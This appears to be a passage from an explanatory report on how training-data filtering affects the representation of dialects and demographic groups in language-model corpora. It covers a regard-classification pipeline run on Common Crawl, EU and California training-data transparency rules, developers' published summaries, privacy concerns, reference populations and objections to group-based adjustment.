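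Another proposal is to add dialects to the benchmarks that steer data selection. If the benchmarks included transcripts of natural AAL speech, methods such as DIDS could give more weight to text that improves predictions of AAL. But if the method averages over tasks, one dialect test among ten counts for only a tenth of the total. The audit would also need a separate test, because a model selected to do well on one set of transcripts might do worse on other speech in the same dialect.

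Communities could help choose both the tests and the training text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend asking members of affected groups how the data represents them, then measuring how often filters wrongly flag the material those members identify. The researchers also want data collection to respect data sovereignty, the principle that a community should control data about itself. This can conflict with the aim of increasing a group's share of the data. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather have their work left out of training.

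### Detecting identities and regard in Common Crawl

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to examine text about groups. The pipeline, developed at IBM, first searches for 97 keywords in ten classes, such as nationality, religion and disability. A small language model then checks whether each keyword refers to people, so "Asian" counts in "Asian visitors" but not in "Asian cuisine". A second model labels the sentence's regard for the group as positive, neutral or negative.

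The researchers used Mixtral, a larger language model, to label training examples for both small models. For the first step, the small model's labels matched Mixtral's moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.59. Human annotators agreed with each other about as well on the few keywords they checked. The regard classifier scored 0.91 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, but Mixtral models had supplied and checked the test labels too. A bias in Mixtral's labels could therefore pass into the classifier without lowering its score.

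Udagawa and colleagues applied the pipeline to sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl. To find stereotypes, they gave each word a score for each group and type of regard:

score = the smaller of (word's frequency near the group ÷ its average frequency near comparable groups) and (share of those sentences with this regard ÷ ⅓)

If "supremacist" is ten times as common near "white" as near the average racial or ethnic keyword, and 90% of the sentences containing both words are negative, the two terms are 10 and 2.7. The score is the smaller term, 2.7. Using the smaller term filters out words that are common near a group but not associated with any particular regard, such as "Lebanese" near "Arab".

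More than 20% of the sentences about white people showed negative regard, the highest share for any racial or ethnic group. The researchers then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. After that, "supremacist" was 19% as likely as before to appear in a sentence about white people, and "terrorist" was 46% as likely as before to appear in one about Arabs.

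Equalizing regard also changes the amount of text about each group. If 200 of 1,000 sentences about one group are negative, the cap leaves 8 of them and the group loses 19% of its sentences, while a group with 50 negative sentences in 1,000 loses about 4%. The cap can also remove accurate reporting. The words most strongly linked to negative regard for Black people included "fatally", "cops" and "shot", so many of those sentences probably reported police violence against them. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the altered text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

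### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

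California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information.

| Information | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Required, with a focus on official EU languages | Not specifically required |
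| Demographic composition | Description required for text the provider crawled; for the data as a whole, only if relevant, readily available and practicable | Not required |
| Filtering methods | General description of measures against illegal content, and of how the provider chose parts of large public datasets | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
| Effects of filtering on groups, dialects or topics | Not required | Not required |

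Neither law requires retention rates or demographic percentages. The EU template explicitly leaves "data selection practices" out of its section on removing illegal content, and under the notice, providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. The general description covers only the processed data, so a reader can't calculate a representation ratio.

The Commission says in its notice that the summaries may help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. But a company could read a fully compliant summary without learning that a filter had removed most of the text in a dialect.

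### What developers have disclosed

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind much of that work, counted 39 and noted that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's regularly updated tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since recorded 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack a required one.

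OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". It mentions filtering for "quality and safety" but gives no demographic description or removal rates. It says that OpenAI uses AI-generated text to supplement languages and subjects with little training data, but it does not name these languages and subjects or give amounts. Such text might help a model learn facts about a neglected subject, but it is a doubtful substitute for a community's own writing.

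The summary for the open model Apertus 1.5 is far more detailed. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the main datasets, counts 1,782 combinations of language and script, and explains which data trained the toxicity classifier. It doesn't report how much text the filters removed from each language or group. The AI Accountability Lab gives the summary an A+ for usefulness, compared with a D+ for GPT-6 Astra's. These grades mainly reflect whether people can use a summary to exercise legal rights such as copyright, so a high grade doesn't show that a developer has measured how its filters affect minorities.

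In a presentation on Apertus, Schlag (2026) reports that respecting website owners' requests to opt out of AI training removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. If the two parts were equal in size beforehand, their representation ratios would be 0.98 for English and 1.02 for the rest. An audit needs figures like these, though the 4% figure combines more than a thousand languages.

Technical papers on open models often contain more than the EU form requires. The Olmo 3 paper gives document counts after successive stages, and the developers of Tucano 2 published the documents that their toxicity filter rejected. The Olmo 3 paper does not break down its counts by dialect or social group, but outsiders can do so using the open data and code. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, only the developer or someone with its permission can produce such counts.

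### Privacy and trade secrets

Auditing by group can harm the people it is meant to protect. A program that guesses writers' race or sexuality creates sensitive records about identifiable people, and many of the guesses will be wrong. Lucy and colleagues advised later users of their data to publish only aggregate results and to paraphrase quotations.

An auditor can reduce the risk by labelling features of the text, such as AAL grammar, instead of the writer's identity, and by deleting the labels after counting. Volunteers could also donate writing for testing the filters. Small groups remain difficult to audit because very low counts can identify individuals and are statistically weak. A strict minimum can exclude the groups with the least text. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, only ten of 17 world regions had the 50 sentences required for statistical analysis.

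Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The European Commission limited its template partly to protect the details of how providers curate data. Publishing a full block list or classifier could help spammers evade it. But a developer could report, for example, that its pipeline kept 30% of sampled AAL documents and 50% of all documents while revealing little about its sources or code. If even that is too sensitive, an independent auditor could inspect the pipeline under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the rates.

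### Choosing a reference population

Auditors can calculate a representation ratio without an outside standard, but they need one to claim that a group has too little text in the final corpus, and there is no agreement on which standard to use.

Whether a corpus under-represents speakers of African American Language (AAL) depends on the population used for comparison. Deas and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Americans speak AAL. That would be some 34 million people, or roughly 2% of the world's English speakers and 0.4% of the world's population. A corpus with 1% AAL would therefore under-represent them relative to the US population and the world's English speakers, but over-represent them relative to the world's population.

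Comparing the corpus with people who write on the web would show whether collection and filtering had changed the balance among existing writers, but it would ignore unequal access to the web. Comparing it with a model's users would help show whether the product serves its customers, but a group that the model serves badly may stop using it, which would lower the share of the corpus expected for that group. Comparing it with the general population avoids both problems, though people who mostly speak a dialect may not want to write in it. An auditor could report several comparisons and let readers decide which one suits their purpose.

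### Whether adjusting for groups is itself a bias

Some critics object to any adjustment by group, whatever the reference population. They argue that giving a text more weight because of who wrote it means judging the author instead of the text, and that developers choose which groups benefit according to their own political preferences.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also criticizes the manipulation of how models represent race or sex. The order concerns outputs and does not prohibit demographic audits or regulate the make-up of training data. A vendor might still hesitate to give one group's writing extra weight, in case officials treated the resulting change in the model's answers as manipulation.

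The objection is strongest against raising a group's share of the training data above its share of the original pool, since someone has to decide which groups deserve an increase and how much. It is weaker against fixing a filter that mistakes a dialect for a foreign language, because the fix applies the filter's stated purpose equally to everyone. It hardly applies to counting what a filter removes, because counting doesn't change the training data.
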